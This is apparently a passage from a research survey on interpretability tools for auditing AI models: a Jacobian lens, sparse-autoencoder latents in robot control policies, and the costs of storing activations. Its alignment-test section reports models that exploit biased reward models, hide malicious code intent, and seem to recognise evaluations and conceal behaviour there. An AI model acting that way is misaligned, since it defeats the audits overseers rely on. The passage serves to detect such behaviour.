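Every axis of the lens has a label from the start, and because the lens doesn't require training a dictionary, its axes don't depend on a random seed. An analyst can plot a word's rank across tokens or layers, which gives a trajectory with named axes. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly at intermediate layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

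The researchers also used the lens in alignment tests. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readout even when the model's output didn't make them explicit. A model trained to get high scores from biased reward models had "reward" and "bias" in its readout, and another inclined to write malicious code had "secretly" and "trick".

During some evaluations, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model suspected a test. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed. Auditors could repeat the sandbox tests on Mythos 5.2 with these representations removed, using the removal of directions for unrelated words as a control.

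The lens covers less than a dictionary aims to. Its basic form has directions only for single tokens, but many important concepts take several tokens to express. The paper describes extensions for longer phrases. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable, and those from the last few mainly show the next token. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens may therefore be better at revealing a plan that the model reasons about than a habit, such as flattery, that needs no deliberation.

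### Following latents through a robot's episode

Sheshadri and colleagues' SAE tool showed latents at separate tokens. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) followed latents through whole episodes of simulated robot control. They compared seven control models, called policies. Three were direct policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into actions, and four were world-action models, which also learn to predict what will happen next.

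The researchers trained separate TopK SAEs on each model's activations for current images, imagined future images (where the model had them) and actions. For each latent, they measured how widely it appeared across episodes, how often it switched on, how long it stayed on and how strong it was. They also computed three scores concerning the future: how the latent's direction compared with later activations, how well its activity predicted later actions, and how persistent it was.

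The persistence score, called horizon stability, measures how often an active latent is active again h steps later, averaged over several values of h. If a latent is active only for the first four steps of a ten-step episode, it is still active one step later in three of four cases and two steps later in two of four, so its score over these two horizons is 0.625. A latent that is always active because the table is always in view scores 1, although it predicts nothing.

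Mai and colleagues labelled a sample of latents by hand, then trained a classifier on all the scores to label the rest. They called latents memorised if they belonged to particular episodes or objects, reactive if they described the present, and predictive if they carried evidence about later states or actions. In LingBot-VA, which generates future images before choosing an action, 53.2% of the working latents for future images were predictive, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% in the direct policies.

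This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the direct policies have no activations for future images. For current images, the share in LingBot-VA was 17.0%, still far higher than in the direct policies. The percentages also depend on how many latents still work after training. A different world-action model had an even higher share of predictive latents for actions, 59.8%, but that dictionary had only 92 working latents.

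In plots of two episodes, some latents were active in specific phases, such as grasping or carrying an object. Predictive latents tended to become active before or across phase changes. An auditor would want this kind of advance warning. But Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative rather than causal, so it doesn't establish that the robot would act differently without these latents.

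The behavioural measurements also show that smooth trajectories can be misleading. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the direct policy π₀.₅ moved smoothly by several measures, but in 53% of all episodes it failed while barely moving. An auditor who took a smooth path in latent space to mean steady pursuit of a goal could make the same mistake.

Mai and colleagues' scores summarise when latents are active, but they don't give a rule for how one internal state leads to the next, and neither do the tools in AuditBench. The Jacobian lens comes closer because it links each layer to the last, but it gives an average response to a small change and can't predict the next state of a particular run. An auditor with a fitted rule could flag the states the rule predicts badly. In an agent, though, every web page and tool result is a new input, so many of the largest errors would probably come from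 harmless new material.

### What a long run costs

A run of 100,000 tokens with 20 active latents per token produces 2 million latent values per layer. In a model with a width of 2,304, such as Gemma-2-2B, the raw activations come to about 230 million values per layer, or 115 times as many. Each latent value must be stored with an index that identifies its latent, which roughly halves that ratio. At two bytes per number, one layer takes 8 megabytes as latents and 461 megabytes as raw activations.

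Other dictionaries save less storage. With 300 active latents per token, close to the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues report for Claude 3 Sonnet, the same run produces 30 million values per layer. The predictable part in temporal feature analysis can use about 2,000 latents per token, or 200 million values, which take more space than the raw activations once the latents' indices are included. Persistent SAEs also have hundreds of nonzero averages per token, but an auditor need store only the 20 or so new activations and can recompute the averages from them.

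An auditor who saves only the latents loses everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which was about a quarter of the variance for the Gemma dictionaries in the earlier sections. The lost part may include rare but very important features. The auditor also can't use the run's exact activations to train a second dictionary, apply the Jacobian lens, or test a new probe.

For a language model, the text itself is a more compact and more complete record. The 100,000 token numbers take up less than half a megabyte, and running them through the same model recovers the activations at every layer, apart from small numerical differences. Because the tokens are already fixed, these differences can't change later tokens, as they could in Jaca and colleagues' generated text. The developer has to keep the exact weights the agent ran on, along with the system instructions, any hidden reasoning and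 any images the agent received. Stored latents would then serve mainly as an index for finding passages to replay.

Computing the latents may take more resources than storing them. An encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 38 million multiplications per token at this width. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and uses each roughly once per token, so encoding one layer adds about 1.5% to the computation needed to run the model, and encoding all 26 layers adds about 38%.

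Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their internal tools too long and noisy for their agent, even though it came from only 50 prompts. They used a language model to remove latents for syntax and drop any token whose latents had no common theme. This made the output manageable, but it could also remove the only token where a latent for a hidden aim was active, if the other latents on that token were for ordinary work.
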